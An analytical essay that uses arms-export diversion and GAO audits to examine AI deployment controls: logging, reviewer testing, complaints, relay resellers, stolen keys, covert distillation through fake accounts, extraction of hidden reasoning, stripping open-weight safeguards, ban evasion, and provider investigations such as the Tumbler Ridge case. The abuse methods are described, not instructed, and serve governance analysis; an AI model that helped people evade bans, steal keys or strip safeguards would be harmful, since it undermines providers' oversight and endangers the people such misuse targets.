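When a team shares one login for an AI tool, the company cannot tell who did what with it. The Afghan army's depot in Kabul had the same problem. Several people there entered stock records under one account because there were too few software licences, so if an entry was false, investigators could not tell who had made it.

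A useful log shows who made each request, when, for which customer or case, and what the tool returned. If an agent did the work, the log should show who started it, because nobody can question or discipline an agent. Users should not be able to edit their own entries. Staff should be able to search the log by the person a request was about. Otherwise, when a woman asks whether someone is using the service to find her, staff may have to read thousands of entries to answer.

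Anthropic's usage policy does not explicitly require deployers to keep logs. This is odd, because without logs a deployer would struggle to show that it had met the policy's other requirements, such as human review.

A log of every search is also a file on everyone that customers have searched for, and a curious employee could misuse it. The deployer should let only a few people read the log, record each time they do, and delete entries after a fixed period. A deployer usually discovers that its logging is poor after a complaint, when it can establish that its account ran a search but not who asked for it.

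### Reviewers who can refuse

Anthropic's policy requires that reviewers have the authority to change a recommendation, but that authority has little effect if doing so annoys a manager whose bonus depends on the sale. Reviewers also need enough time, the original documents as well as the model's summary, and a manager who will support them when they reject a recommendation.

Reviewers also have to check for the right risk. American trainers in Afghanistan used checklists to assess army units. One that GAO examined covered seven aspects of logistics but didn't specifically mention accountability for weapons, so a conscientious trainer could have completed it and missed the main risk. Similarly, someone who reviews search results only for accuracy will approve a stalker's search that returns the victim's correct address.

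A deployer can't easily tell from its approval records whether review works. A reviewer who approves 999 requests out of 1,000 may have honest customers or may be clicking "approve" without reading. The deployer can find out by planting improper requests among the real ones, much as airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. If it plants 40 over three months and the reviewer stops 28, the reviewer catches about 70 per cent of requests like those. Managers should tell reviewers that these tests take place and check the workload before blaming anyone for a poor result.

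### Complaints and reports to the provider

A deployer needs a public address for complaints, because a help desk that asks for an account number shuts out victims who are not customers. If the deployer first learns of misuse from the press, its complaints channel has probably failed. Whoever answers complaints should be able to search the logs and suspend an account while they investigate.

The company should reply to complaints with some care, because a fraudster might complain to learn whether he is being investigated, and a stalker might pose as the woman he is looking for. The company can say that it has looked into the complaint and acted on it without revealing who searched or what they found. A real victim will want to know more, and the company should tell her how the police or a court can obtain the searcher's name.

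Employees also need a way to report problems. Segal notes that someone who ran malicious code during a job interview can't report it without admitting to job hunting, though he had no information that this happened at Binance. He suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish people who come forward, which requires almost nothing of them.

When a deployer catches a customer misusing the model, it should tell the provider, which can check whether the same person is using other products built on that model. The deployer should identify the account and describe what the misuse involved and when it happened, but can usually leave out the victim's details. Anthropic's policy lists an email address and a feedback button for reporting harmful outputs, but does not require deployers to report their customers' misuse.

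Deployers also have a reason not to report problems, since the provider might suspend them. Similarly, advisers in Afghanistan suspected that a police logistics chief who repeatedly refused to list his weapons' serial numbers might be hiding gaps in the stock. A provider could adapt Segal's remedy by promising to count a prompt, complete report in the deployer's favour.

### What the cloud model leaves out

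Cloud companies and their customers already divide security work under what the industry calls the shared responsibility model, so both sides should know who was responsible when something goes wrong. The cloud company guards the buildings and maintains the machines, and the customer decides who gets an account and which files each person can open. The division varies with the product. A customer that rents a bare server has to update the software on it, while one that subscribes to a finished email service leaves that to the cloud company.

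ShanShan Pa, a compliance specialist writing for ISACA, an association for IT auditors, extends this scheme to AI. She compares the model provider to a car manufacturer, the operator of a platform built on the model to a dealer or rental company, and the customer to the driver. The model provider secures the model and sets the basic terms of use. The platform operator follows those terms, passes them on to customers, controls access, monitors use and keeps audit logs. The customer checks the output and is ultimately responsible for how the AI is used.

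Pa's scheme covers most of the deployer's controls, but not handling complaints from outsiders or reporting misuse to the provider. The cloud version was designed mainly to protect a customer's data from intruders. In misuse, the customer may be the threat, and the person at risk has no contract with anyone in the chain. A pedestrian can note a car's number plate, and the police can trace the owner. Someone whom a stranger tracks down with an AI tool has no comparable recourse unless the deployer keeps logs and answers complaints.

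Public rules can have a similar gap. The EU's AI Act allocates duties to model providers, system providers and deployers, but Gardhouse and colleagues find that it gives malicious misuse relatively little attention. A voluntary code for model providers covers such misuse more fully.

### A client tracks a journalist

Suppose a firm builds an investigative search tool on a hosted model and sells it mostly to law firms and insurers. The tool searches court filings, company registers and social media. A security consultancy signs up, saying it investigates fraud. Over three weeks, one of its employees runs 30 searches on a journalist who is writing about the consultancy's largest customer. He works out where she lives, which gym she uses and whom she has been meeting.

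The firm and its client share the deployer's role here, since the firm decided what the tool could find and the client chose the target. If the model were Claude, the client's searches would plainly break Anthropic's usage policy. The firm might have broken it too if it had designed the tool to follow people.

| Control | Who must run it | What record proves it | Who answers if it was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
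| Knowing the customer | The firm | Proof of the client's identity and business, with the date of the last check | The firm |
| Limits on use | The firm restricts what the tool can find; the client decides which staff may use it | The tool's settings and the list of approved users | The firm for an intrusive feature, the client for giving access too freely |
| Protecting access | The firm guards its key to the model; the client guards its staff's logins | A list of keys and logins, with an owner for each | Whichever of them failed to protect the key or login |
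| Logs | The firm | An entry for every search, with the user, time, target and case number | The firm |
| Human review | A supervisor at the client; the firm, for repeated searches on one private person | The reviewer's name, decision and reasons | The client, and also the firm if 30 searches set off no review |
| Complaints | The firm | The complaint, the reply and the dates of both | The firm |
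| Telling the provider | The firm | A dated report and the provider's acknowledgement | The firm, or the provider if it ignored the report |

If the consultancy's employee acted alone, perhaps as a favour to the customer, an attentive supervisor could have stopped him. But if the director ordered the searches, the client's approvals and logins would protect nobody, even if they were all in order. The firm therefore cannot leave every check to its clients.

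A rule that sends the third search on the same private person to a reviewer would work better than reading a random sample of searches. It would bring up the journalist's name before the client had finished, and the reviewer could see all three searches together. If the firm read a random 5 per cent of searches, it would have almost an 80 per cent chance of drawing at least one of the 30 improper searches, but a single search may look innocent. If the reader recognised only half the improper searches, the chance of catching the client would fall to about 53 per cent.

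The client can still lie to the reviewer, for example by entering the number of a fraud case that doesn't exist. The firm could ask for a document from the case, such as a letter of instruction from an insurer. The journalist's complaint would also help most here, because she can explain what she has been writing about and who might want to stop her.

### When the deployer is small

A start-up with three employees cannot run a review department, but it can, at little cost, give each person a separate login, put a spending cap on every key, keep a list of its agents and publish an address for complaints. Platforms can supply access controls and logs as standard features, which is cheaper than having every small customer build its own.

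Human review is harder to afford. Suppose the start-up handles 2,000 searches a month and a proper review takes five minutes. Reviewing them all would take 167 hours, roughly one person's full-time job. If only 100 of the searches concern private individuals, reviewing those would take a little over eight hours. The firm could avoid those reviews too by removing the feature that finds private individuals, although it would lose some customers.

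Small firms may also have little financial reason to run these controls. In the earlier accident example, a firm with only $100,000 to lose saved money by skipping $5,000 of checks. Providers may therefore have to make some controls a condition of supply. A provider could keep the riskiest features off until the deployer shows it a sample log and explains who reviews searches. The Afghan police example showed that such a rule does little if the supplier waives it whenever it is in a hurry.

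Some honest start-ups would then have to give up a product that a larger rival could still sell. That would hurt competition, but a firm that can't afford the necessary controls shouldn't offer the product without them, just as a pharmacy that can't afford a locked cabinet shouldn't keep morphine on an open shelf. The requirements should also fit the product. A firm that uses a model to suggest recipes needs to protect its access key and give customers a way to complain, but it has little need to ask them why they want a recipe.

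## When capability reaches people who were never approved

A weapon or an AI model can end up with somebody its supplier has never heard of. Arms officials call this diversion, which *Preventing Diversion* (Marsh, 2019) defines as movement from authorised to unauthorised possession or use, during or after a transfer. AI providers face diversion too, through stolen keys and unauthorised resellers. Someone who can only query a model may also be able to copy some of its abilities, a problem that is rarer in the arms trade.

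### How weapons go astray

Some weapons never reach the approved buyer. A broker may present a forged end-user certificate, or use a genuine one and deliver the shipment to someone else. The Arms Trade Treaty's *Possible Measures to Prevent and Address Diversion* (2018), a list from a working group of the treaty's member states, suggests simple checks. The exporting government can ask the importing government through diplomatic channels whether it issued the certificate. After delivery, it can compare the signature on the receipt with a list of authorised signatories and contact those signatories directly. It should obtain their contact details in advance, because a forger could supply his own phone number.

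Other weapons are diverted after they reach the intended recipient. The Intercept's *The State Department Isn't Telling Congress* describes thefts from depots, corrupt commanders, transfers to proxy forces and loss. A promise not to pass weapons on does little to prevent theft. The working group also warns that a new delivery can put the recipient's existing weapons at greater risk, presumably because an army with new rifles has less reason to guard its old ones. It suggests selling new small arms only after verifying that the buyer has destroyed old stock.

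### Tracing the Islamic State's weapons

Between July 2014 and November 2017, Conflict Armament Research, a British research group, sent investigators to the front lines in Iraq and Syria to find out where Islamic State (IS) got its arms. Its report, *Weapons of the Islamic State* (2017), covers 1,832 weapons and 40,984 units of ammunition that other forces had recovered from IS.

The investigators photographed each item and its markings and recorded where they had examined it. For items of particular interest, they sent the markings to the manufacturer or its government and asked who the buyer was. If the export records survived, the investigators usually learned the buyer's name and often a date, and could then ask the buyer what had happened next. Each step depended on somebody having kept records and being willing to share them. Most loose cartridges had no lot number, so the investigators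 could not trace them.

Serial numbers can be informative even when nobody replies. South of Mosul, the investigators examined 122 Chinese light machine guns from one IS cache. Their serial numbers were so close together that the guns had probably come from a single buyer in one large diversion.

The fastest diversion in the study involved an anti-tank missile tube. Bulgaria exported it to the US Army on 12 December 2015 through an Indiana company, Kiesler Police Supply. The army had signed a certificate naming the United States as the end user. Iraqi police recovered the tube from IS in Ramadi on 9 February 2016, 59 days after the export. In between, according to Conflict Armament Research, it went to a party in the Syrian war. The diversion may have taken much less than 59 days, because the records do not show when the tube left American possession. A Syrian opposition group later published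 photographs of its fighters with a missile from the same lot, with a serial number 79 away from that of the recovered tube.

The United States did not answer the group's request to trace the tube. In a statement to The Washington Post, reported by NDTV, a Pentagon spokesman did not dispute that IS had obtained weapons supplied by the United States, and said the department would take any alleged diversion seriously. Romania had also sold the US Army thousands of anti-armour rockets under certificates that ruled out re-export, and some of those rockets were found with IS in Fallujah. The United States had apparently broken several of these commitments, although it requires the same kind from its own customers.

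But IS had other sources. Of 67 replies the investigators received from governments, 42 concerned weapons originally sold to Iraq, most of which IS had presumably captured in battle. That proportion may not hold for all of IS's weapons, because the investigators traced only selected items and some governments never replied.

### Armoured vehicles in Yemen

The United Arab Emirates gave American armoured vehicles to the Giants Brigades, an ultra-conservative militia fighting on its side in Yemen. CNN (2019) filmed American weapons in the militia's hands. The Saudi-led coalition, which included the Emirates, denied supplying weapons to third parties and called the idea "illogical".

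In *The US cleared the way for a new arms sale*, a 2020 CNN report carried by KVIA, an Emirati official argued that the militia was part of Yemen's forces and under direct Emirati supervision, and that the vehicles therefore remained in the coalition's "collective possession". The Pentagon said it had never allowed American weapons to be handed to other factions. Later in 2019 the militia sided with southern separatists and used the vehicles against Yemeni government forces, which Saudi Arabia had also armed with American weapons. In another report carried by KVIA, an Emirati official told CNN that all American equipment had stayed under Emirati oversight except for four vehicles the enemy had captured.

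The State Department investigated and told some congressional leaders it was satisfied that no transfers had taken place, according to CNN's source. In May 2020 the Pentagon approved a possible sale of up to 4,569 more armoured vehicles to the Emirates. The government did not publish its findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether it accepted the argument about supervision or had evidence that CNN lacked.

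A better test of supervision would be whether the Emirates could have taken the vehicles back when the militia changed its allegiance. If they couldn't, they had given up control, however the arrangement was described on paper. Similarly, a company that lets strangers use an AI model through its account has passed on the access if it doesn't know who they are and can't stop them, even if it describes them as its own users.

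### Article 11 and what tracing can do

Article 11 of the United Nations' *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) requires every member state involved in a transfer, including importers and transit countries, to take measures against diversion. The exporter must assess the risk beforehand and consider ways to reduce it, such as joint programmes with the importer. It may also ask for more documents or refuse the export. States must exchange information where appropriate and feasible.

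A state that detects a diversion must take "appropriate measures". These may include warning other affected states, examining the shipment and opening an investigation, but each state chooses which to take. The treaty only encourages states to share what they learn about illicit brokers, smuggling routes and methods of concealment. Article 12 requires them to keep records of export authorisations or actual exports for at least ten years. The treaty did not bind every party to the missile sale, because the United States signed it but never ratified it.

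Tracing can identify a weapon's last lawful holder and narrow down when the weapon went missing, though it cannot get the weapon back. European Union rules require governments to consider whether a buyer has kept its earlier promises on re-export before licensing more sales, and a trace can show that the buyer broke them. Tracing can also clear a supplier. Conflict Armament Research stresses that neither the manufacturers it names nor their governments acted unlawfully. It puts most of the blame on governments and others that acquire weapons lawfully and then divert them.

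### How access to AI models leaks

| Diversion of arms | Closest AI counterpart | What the provider can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer presents a forged certificate | A customer uses a false identity or a shell company | Close the account |
| The approved recipient passes the arms on | A reseller or relay service sells access to people the provider refuses | Close the accounts behind the service |
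| Thieves or enemy soldiers take the arms | A thief uses a stolen key or login | Cancel the key or login |
| A rival dismantles a weapon and builds its own | A rival trains a model on the answers | Block further requests, though the rival keeps what it has collected |
| No close counterpart | Anyone downloads published weights | Nothing about copies already downloaded |

A relay service takes requests from people a provider does not serve and forwards them through accounts that appear to belong to acceptable customers. Anthropic says that the operators of these services often use false identities and stolen payment cards and access keys. Some also save and sell their customers' conversations. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company SenseTime bought conversations with Claude from such sellers to train its own models.

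Another Chinese AI company, MiniMax, allegedly ran a relay service through a shell company with no visible connection to it. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax wanted to collect the conversations. That is plausible, though a reseller might also stock only foreign models because its customers cannot easily get them elsewhere.

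People who buy cheap access may be cheated themselves. One criminal group advertised discounted Claude but sent its customers' requests to a different model. The group also stole their Anthropic logins and sold them to other resellers.

In spring 2026, one French-speaking activist spent a month attacking European political parties, media outlets and think tanks using only stolen keys. Another group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It failed to reach the model but stole working keys from one AI vendor. Anthropic says the thieves took these keys from its customers and did not break into its own systems.

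Like a serial number, a key leads an investigator to the last lawful holder, who may have had it stolen. To trace it further, the provider needs to know who opened each account, how they paid and when they used it. The provider could keep those details for years, as Article 12 requires for arms exports, and still delete the conversations quickly.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. Anthropic objects when a rival distils Anthropic's models covertly, on a large scale and without permission.

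In June 2026, Anthropic told US senators that people linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, Anthropic had attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba. It said they had made Claude write out its reasoning so that Alibaba could train Qwen models on it. The two counts cover overlapping periods, and Anthropic has not explained how they relate.

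The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, had received no reply from Alibaba when it published its story on the June accusation. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, who called distillation a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of trying to hold back China's progress. Tian formerly headed a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later also accused. He is right that the technique is common, but that does not address the charge of using false accounts.

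Anthropic also accuses Moonshot AI of sending customers' requests to Claude and passing off the answers as those of its own model, Kimi. Over ten days, Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. It saved at least some of the exchanges to train its models. One customer, probably connected to the Chinese military, asked what he thought was Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a specific person in Chengdu. Because he reached Claude unknowingly through Moonshot, Anthropic could not have kept him out by screening him at sign-up.

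If the Moonshot requests were spread evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day, about as many as an ordinary office worker might. The Alibaba operation was easier to notice because, at its peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or roughly 850 each. A limit on each account's use might have caught the Alibaba accounts but would have missed Moonshot's. To find accounts like Moonshot's, a provider has to notice what thousands of low-volume accounts have in common.

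These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the firms it accuses and forbids customers to train rival models on Claude. Outsiders don't have the account records needed to check the figures. Anthropic's report has some credibility because it includes details that make the company's safeguards look poor, such as successful attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning, but it gives only Anthropic's side.

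The extent to which copying endangers the public is also debatable. Much of the harm is commercial, because a rival cheaply gets what Anthropic spent heavily to develop. On safety, Anthropic argues that a copied model does not inherit Claude's safeguards. In Anthropic's own experiments, distillation helped a model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied conversations contained little about those subjects. This is a serious concern, although the company that copies a model can add its own safeguards.

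### Bans that lasted days

In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform in its chikungunya investigation and worked with partners to take down the relays the platform used. The operator was back within days. Within weeks, the platform's developers were working from ordinary subscriptions under new identities, while its users still reached Claude through partners that did not store their requests. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's operators also recovered quickly, moving to another pool of accounts when it banned one.

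Unlike a government that loses its right to buy American weapons, a relay operator can come back the next week under another name, so closing accounts one at a time achieves little. Anthropic tries to link suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together. It can also demand proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. These checks will inconvenience some honest travellers and users of privacy tools, so a provider should let them appeal.

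Better safeguards on a model can help even when bans fail, but they can also lead people to use other models instead. Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, reportedly tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable but gave up because the safeguards degraded the results. Its staff then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker safeguards.

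### Smuggled chips

The chips that train and run AI models can also reach people who were never approved to use them. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022, and a smuggler can try to evade this by buying them through a company in a country where the sale is legal. Chips are more like rifles than model access is. They have serial numbers, a buyer cannot copy them, and a large AI project needs thousands, which are harder to hide than a stolen key. A seller could visit the buyer's data centre a year later and count them. But if someone in China were renting the chips over the internet, the seller would still find every chip in place. As with the Jeeps in Guatemala, counting the equipment would not show who was using it or why.

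### Who answers for a leak

The four tests of responsibility produce different results for different kinds of leak. In the cases below, a thief uses a company's stolen key for hacking, an authorised reseller sells access to a fraudster without checking who he is, and a hobbyist removes an open-weight model's safeguards and publishes the altered version, which a criminal then uses.

| | Stolen key | Careless reseller | Modified open-weight model |
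|---|---|---|---|
| Who should have known? | The key's owner, once its usage looked strange; the provider, if it could see the same pattern | The reseller | The hobbyist; the original publisher, in general terms |
| Who could have prevented it? | The owner and the provider | The reseller; the provider, by checking on the reseller | The publisher before release; the hobbyist; to some extent, the site hosting the altered copy |
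| Who chose the harmful purpose? | The thief | The fraudster | The criminal |
| Who profited? | The thief, and the provider if it bills the owner | The fraudster, the reseller and the provider | The criminal, and perhaps nobody else |

The owner of the stolen key is a victim, but it deserves some blame if it left the key in a public app or ignored a sudden jump in its bill. The provider's share of the blame depends on what it could detect, and it may have better evidence than the owner that the key's use has changed. A provider that charges the owner for all of the thief's usage earns money from the theft. It could correct this by refunding owners who had protected their keys.

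The careless reseller has a weaker excuse, because checking customers was its job. But the provider chose the reseller and can test it by sending people with false stories to buy access, as GAO did with American arms sellers. If the reseller wrongly accepts half of such applicants, five independent attempts have about a 97 per cent chance of exposing its carelessness. A provider that never checks its resellers shares the blame for what they let through. A provider bears much less blame for a relay like Moonshot's alleged one, which deceived the provider as well as the customers.

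In the third case, the hobbyist knew what the safeguards were for, removed them and gave the result to everyone. In effect he became a publisher himself and should answer for his version. The original publisher did not choose that change, but it knew that people could retrain the model and that some would try to remove its refusals. It should therefore have tested how dangerous the model was without them, because testing the model with its refusals intact shows little about the version a criminal will use.

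The site that hosts the altered copy can take it down, which at least makes it harder to find.

### Should publishers of open weights answer for misuse?

Publishing a model's weights authorises almost everyone to have them, so a criminal who downloads them has not diverted them in the usual sense, though he may break the licence by how he uses them. Project Ploughshares' *The risk of diversion in the arms transfer cycle* argues that the Arms Trade Treaty treats unauthorised use as at least as serious as an unauthorised user. By that standard, someone who was allowed to have an open-weight model can still divert it by using it in an unauthorised way.

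The first argument for holding the publisher responsible is that it cannot undo a release. If it does not test the model or remove dangerous material beforehand, everyone else has to deal with the result.

Removing dangerous material from the training data may weaken a skill without eliminating it. Suppose a publisher's last model scored 30 per cent on a hacking test, and its new one would score 90 without filtering but scores 80 with it. The new model is still far better at hacking than the old one. Someone with suitable data might also be able to train some of the lost skill back into the model.

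One argument against holding publishers responsible for everything done with their models is that they can know little about later use. They never meet most users, many of whom have good reasons to want a model they can run privately. A hospital, for example, may not want to send patients' records to another company. Such broad responsibility might also lead careful publishers to stop releasing models, while those beyond the reach of the courts carried on.

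In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert would allow open-weight models to be published by default. A government could block a release only with clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had reached that level, but he thought one eventually would. He also assigns duties to the sites that distribute models, based on what they control. They would check where files came from and whether anyone had tampered with them.

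The two sides are closer than the public argument suggests. Buytaert reports that more than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights, and that critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban. Amodei denied this, calling open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He supported compulsory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. The remaining dispute is mostly about which capabilities are dangerous enough to justify a restriction, and who should decide.

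Buytaert's first condition compares each new model with what people can already get, including the last open release, so a series of releases could each pass the test and together make a large difference. In the invented example, a next model that scored 85 per cent would look like a small step from 80, but it would be 55 points above the model from two releases earlier. Comparing each model with a fixed starting point as well would show the cumulative increase.

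His second condition makes sense for a government, which should not ban a model if the ban would just send people to an equivalent one abroad. It is less useful for judging the publisher, because a publisher, like an arms seller, is not excused by the existence of another supplier.

A fair rule would hold publishers responsible for the decision to release a model and the care they took over it, but not automatically for every crime that followed. They should test a version without safeguards, remove dangerous material where the benefit justifies the loss, and publish test scores from before and after any filtering so that outsiders have specific results to question. Outsiders cannot tell from a score alone how much damage a criminal could do with the model, so a publisher that relies on one should explain why it thinks the remaining risk is acceptable.

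## Investigating a suspected violation and acting on it

When a supplier receives an alert or a complaint, or learns that a weapon is in the wrong hands, someone has to investigate and decide what to do. In the United States, the State Department does this when a foreign government may have broken its promises about American arms. GAO audited this work in its September 2025 review and found that many cases had stalled.

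### 158 incidents

The auditors examined records from January 2019 to February 2025 and interviewed American military officials at ten diplomatic posts. They also studied 12 incidents more closely, but chose them for variety, so those cases cannot show how common each problem was. The audit left out weapons that American companies sell abroad under licence, which John Lindsay-Poland, a campaigner quoted by The Intercept, says are part of the bulk of US arms exports.

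The State Department did not systematically track possible violations, so the best available list was the Pentagon's. It contained 158 incidents, 53 of them still open. The State Department had known about 23 of those for more than three years.

A case could be closed without anyone having reached a conclusion. The list gave a clear finding for only 32 of the 105 closed cases. In April 2022, for example, the department learned that an adversary had obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile. The list recorded the missile's serial number and showed that the case closed in 2024, but the official responsible told GAO that he had never investigated it. In March 2025, an official could not remember a five-year-old report that an American military vehicle had gone to a terrorist organisation, although that case was still open.

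The department could investigate suspected violations and act on them when it tried. In early 2023, it read the agreements, consulted lawyers and established in about two months that a partner's transfer of vehicles between its own units was not a violation. In another case, it confirmed an unauthorised transfer, paused security assistance to the country and redirected millions of dollars.

The law requires the department to report promptly to Congress when it receives information that a substantial violation *may* have occurred, and to report any unauthorised transfer immediately, whether or not it is substantial. But officials usually waited until they had confirmed a violation. They told Congress about three incidents in six years, and judged none of them substantial. One involved poorly secured equipment, and the other two involved vehicles that a hostile armed group was using in the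 same country. The department took 30 weeks to assess and report the second vehicle case.

The department reported three of 158 incidents and could not show that it had considered whether to report most of the others. Some incidents were probably as minor as a missing lock, so the low number of reports does not prove a cover-up. The department also could not confirm that it had told Congress about five apparently unauthorised transfers.

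American officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the 12 partners in GAO's sample while those partners' incidents were under investigation. These approvals were not necessarily wrong, since a suspected violation may not be confirmed, and freezing an ally's purchases over a few lost night-vision devices would be excessive. However, the department could not document any findings or actions for ten of the 12 incidents, so the officials approving the sales had little information about them to consider.

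### Why the cases stalled

The State Department had never told the Pentagon which incidents it wanted to hear about. One official thought embassy staff should report every lapse in security at sensitive weapons stores, while another thought staff could deal with a hole in a fence themselves. Military officials therefore used their own judgement. Seventeen incidents reached the State Department more than a month after they reached the Pentagon agency that keeps the list, and one took over a year. A defence official told GAO that staff might not report badly stored night-vision devices for fear of harming relations with the partner.

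The department had set no deadlines or required steps, and its manual did not assign investigations to any office. The arms transfers office had handled them since about 2019, alongside its other work. It kept no proper case files, so its staff searched old emails to answer GAO's questions. A 1993 memo explained how to pass cases to the under secretary, but the officials GAO interviewed had never heard of it.

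Findings often did not reach the people who needed them. Staff at one embassy heard nothing about the incidents they had reported and assumed the department had found no violations, so they had no reason to take extra precautions with that partner.

The department already had a better example to follow. In 2023 it introduced a process for handling reports that American weapons had harmed civilians. That process assigned responsibility and set out three stages, from analysing the incident to deciding on a response, but even it had no way to receive allegations from outsiders. When GAO recommended adding one, the department replied that considering such allegations would be impractical. This answer is weak because 12 of the incidents on the Pentagon's list came from news reports or social media.

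The department accepted all six recommendations from the 2025 audit, but GAO's status page still lists every one as open. The department plans to write guidance, keep records of its investigations and update its manual. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter of 1 September to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, asks him to give priority to two of the recommendations, which are to record findings and to write rules on when to tell Congress. GAO cannot compel him to do either. The Silver Shield Act, a 2025 bill described by Mondaq, would require an annual count of incidents not yet investigated. This would take little effort and make the backlog harder to ignore, because Congress could see it.

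### Questions for an AI provider

An AI provider could have the same weaknesses, and would find them easier to fix because it controls its own records and staff.

| Weakness at the State Department | Question for a provider | A reasonable answer |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of an incident worth reporting | What triggers an inquiry? | Repeated alerts on one account, or a single credible complaint from a victim |
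| No office formally in charge | Who decides? | A named team outside sales, with a second person's approval for large customers |
| No deadlines | How fast? | Hours if somebody may be in danger and 30 days for most other cases, with overdue cases going to a senior manager |
| Few recorded findings | What record does it keep? | The evidence, the decision and the reasons, including when it decides to do nothing |
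| New sales during open investigations | Does a finding affect the next contract? | Sales staff check the record before a renewal, and a senior manager signs if a case is open |

Short deadlines would also make the last rule easier to follow. A provider can reasonably delay a renewal for a month while it investigates, but few companies would delay one for three years.

Providers have published little about how they investigate suspected violations and act on them. Anthropic's page on threat intelligence describes six steps, from detecting suspicious activity to banning accounts and sharing the lessons, but gives no thresholds or deadlines. Providers have good reason to keep exact thresholds private, since abusers who knew them could stay just below them. That reason doesn't apply to deadlines, because a stalker, for example, gains very little from knowing that the provider aims to answer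 complaints within two days.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI had a threshold, a review process and people to make the decision, and the result was still disastrous. In June 2025, its automated system flagged a ChatGPT account. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the system looks for misuse such as activity that may further violence. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police.

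OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. In a letter to a Canadian minister, it said it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" at the time. Canadian police allege that in February 2026 the account's owner, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge before taking her own life.

She got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name, according to *OpenAI Bows to Canadian Pressure Over Tumbler Ridge Shooting Failures* (2026). The company promised to lower its threshold for alerting the police and to set up direct contacts with them.

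Imminence was a poor test for the reviewers to apply, because a chat log seldom shows when somebody plans to act, and a person who is months away from an attack may be easier to stop than one who is about to carry it out. But the reviewers are easier to condemn in hindsight. A provider with hundreds of millions of users will see many violent fantasies, most from people who will never hurt anyone, and a lower threshold will send police to the homes of some novelists and angry teenagers.

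*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, proposes a law that would require providers to report clear threats. Because such a law might not settle a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat was less clear, the article also suggests an independent panel of experts for difficult cases. The panel is the more useful idea here, because it would move the decision from a company to people trained to assess violence. However, it would have to answer within hours, and its members would read the private conversations of people, most of whom had committed no crime.

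### Warnings, suspensions and bans

Anthropic lists warning, suspension and termination as its possible responses. A provider can also take useful intermediate steps, such as switching off one feature, asking for proof of identity or telling a deployer to remove one of its users.

The choice should depend partly on how many innocent people would lose the service. Suppose, with invented figures, that the background-checking firm has 300 customers, and one may be a stalker. Closing the firm's whole account for a day costs its customers about $6,000 in lost work. If the suspicion is correct, leaving the stalker active for that day does $60,000 of expected harm. Closing the account is worthwhile only if the probability that he is a stalker exceeds

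$6,000 ÷ $60,000 = 10 per cent.

Blocking only the suspect would cost him about $20 if he were honest, so a probability of one in 3,000 would justify a day's pause while somebody checks, but not a permanent ban. To block one person, the provider needs the deployer to attach to each request a code that shows which user sent it. The code doesn't have to reveal the user's name.

Advance notice suits a customer that has misunderstood a rule and can correct its behaviour. A provider should not warn a hacker before a ban, but it can still explain the ban when it takes effect. The explanation should name the rule and describe the evidence in general terms, so that an honest customer knows what to dispute.

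Providers should also disclose restrictions that users might not notice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that Anthropic agreed in June to tell people when it rejects or downgrades their requests over national security concerns. Without such notice, a researcher might rely on an answer without knowing that it came from a weaker model.

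An appeal is most valuable when a provider has applied a blunt rule. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports complaints that Anthropic blocked people after they proved their identity with Russian documents. The complaints come from users' own online posts, and Anthropic may have had other reasons for blocking them. But a Russian passport does not show where its holder lives, and a person reviewing an appeal could ask for proof of residence.

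Even a justified ban can hurt bystanders. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) relays unverified complaints from November that closures affected shared team accounts and that some users could not open saved chats. If one member of a team breaks the rules, the others should not lose months of work. The provider could block new requests but let the rest of the team download their files for 30 days, unless the files are dangerous.

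Deployers also need to prepare for a sudden loss of service, which can happen even when no customer has done anything wrong. In June 2026, Anthropic halted access to a model after the Trump administration declared the company's most advanced models a security risk and banned all users outside the United States, according to Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026). A hospital that relies on a single provider should have a tested substitute, or at least a way to work on paper for a few days.

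### What the published numbers leave out

Anthropic publishes counts of bans and appeals, which changed sharply between the last two half-years.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3% | 11% |

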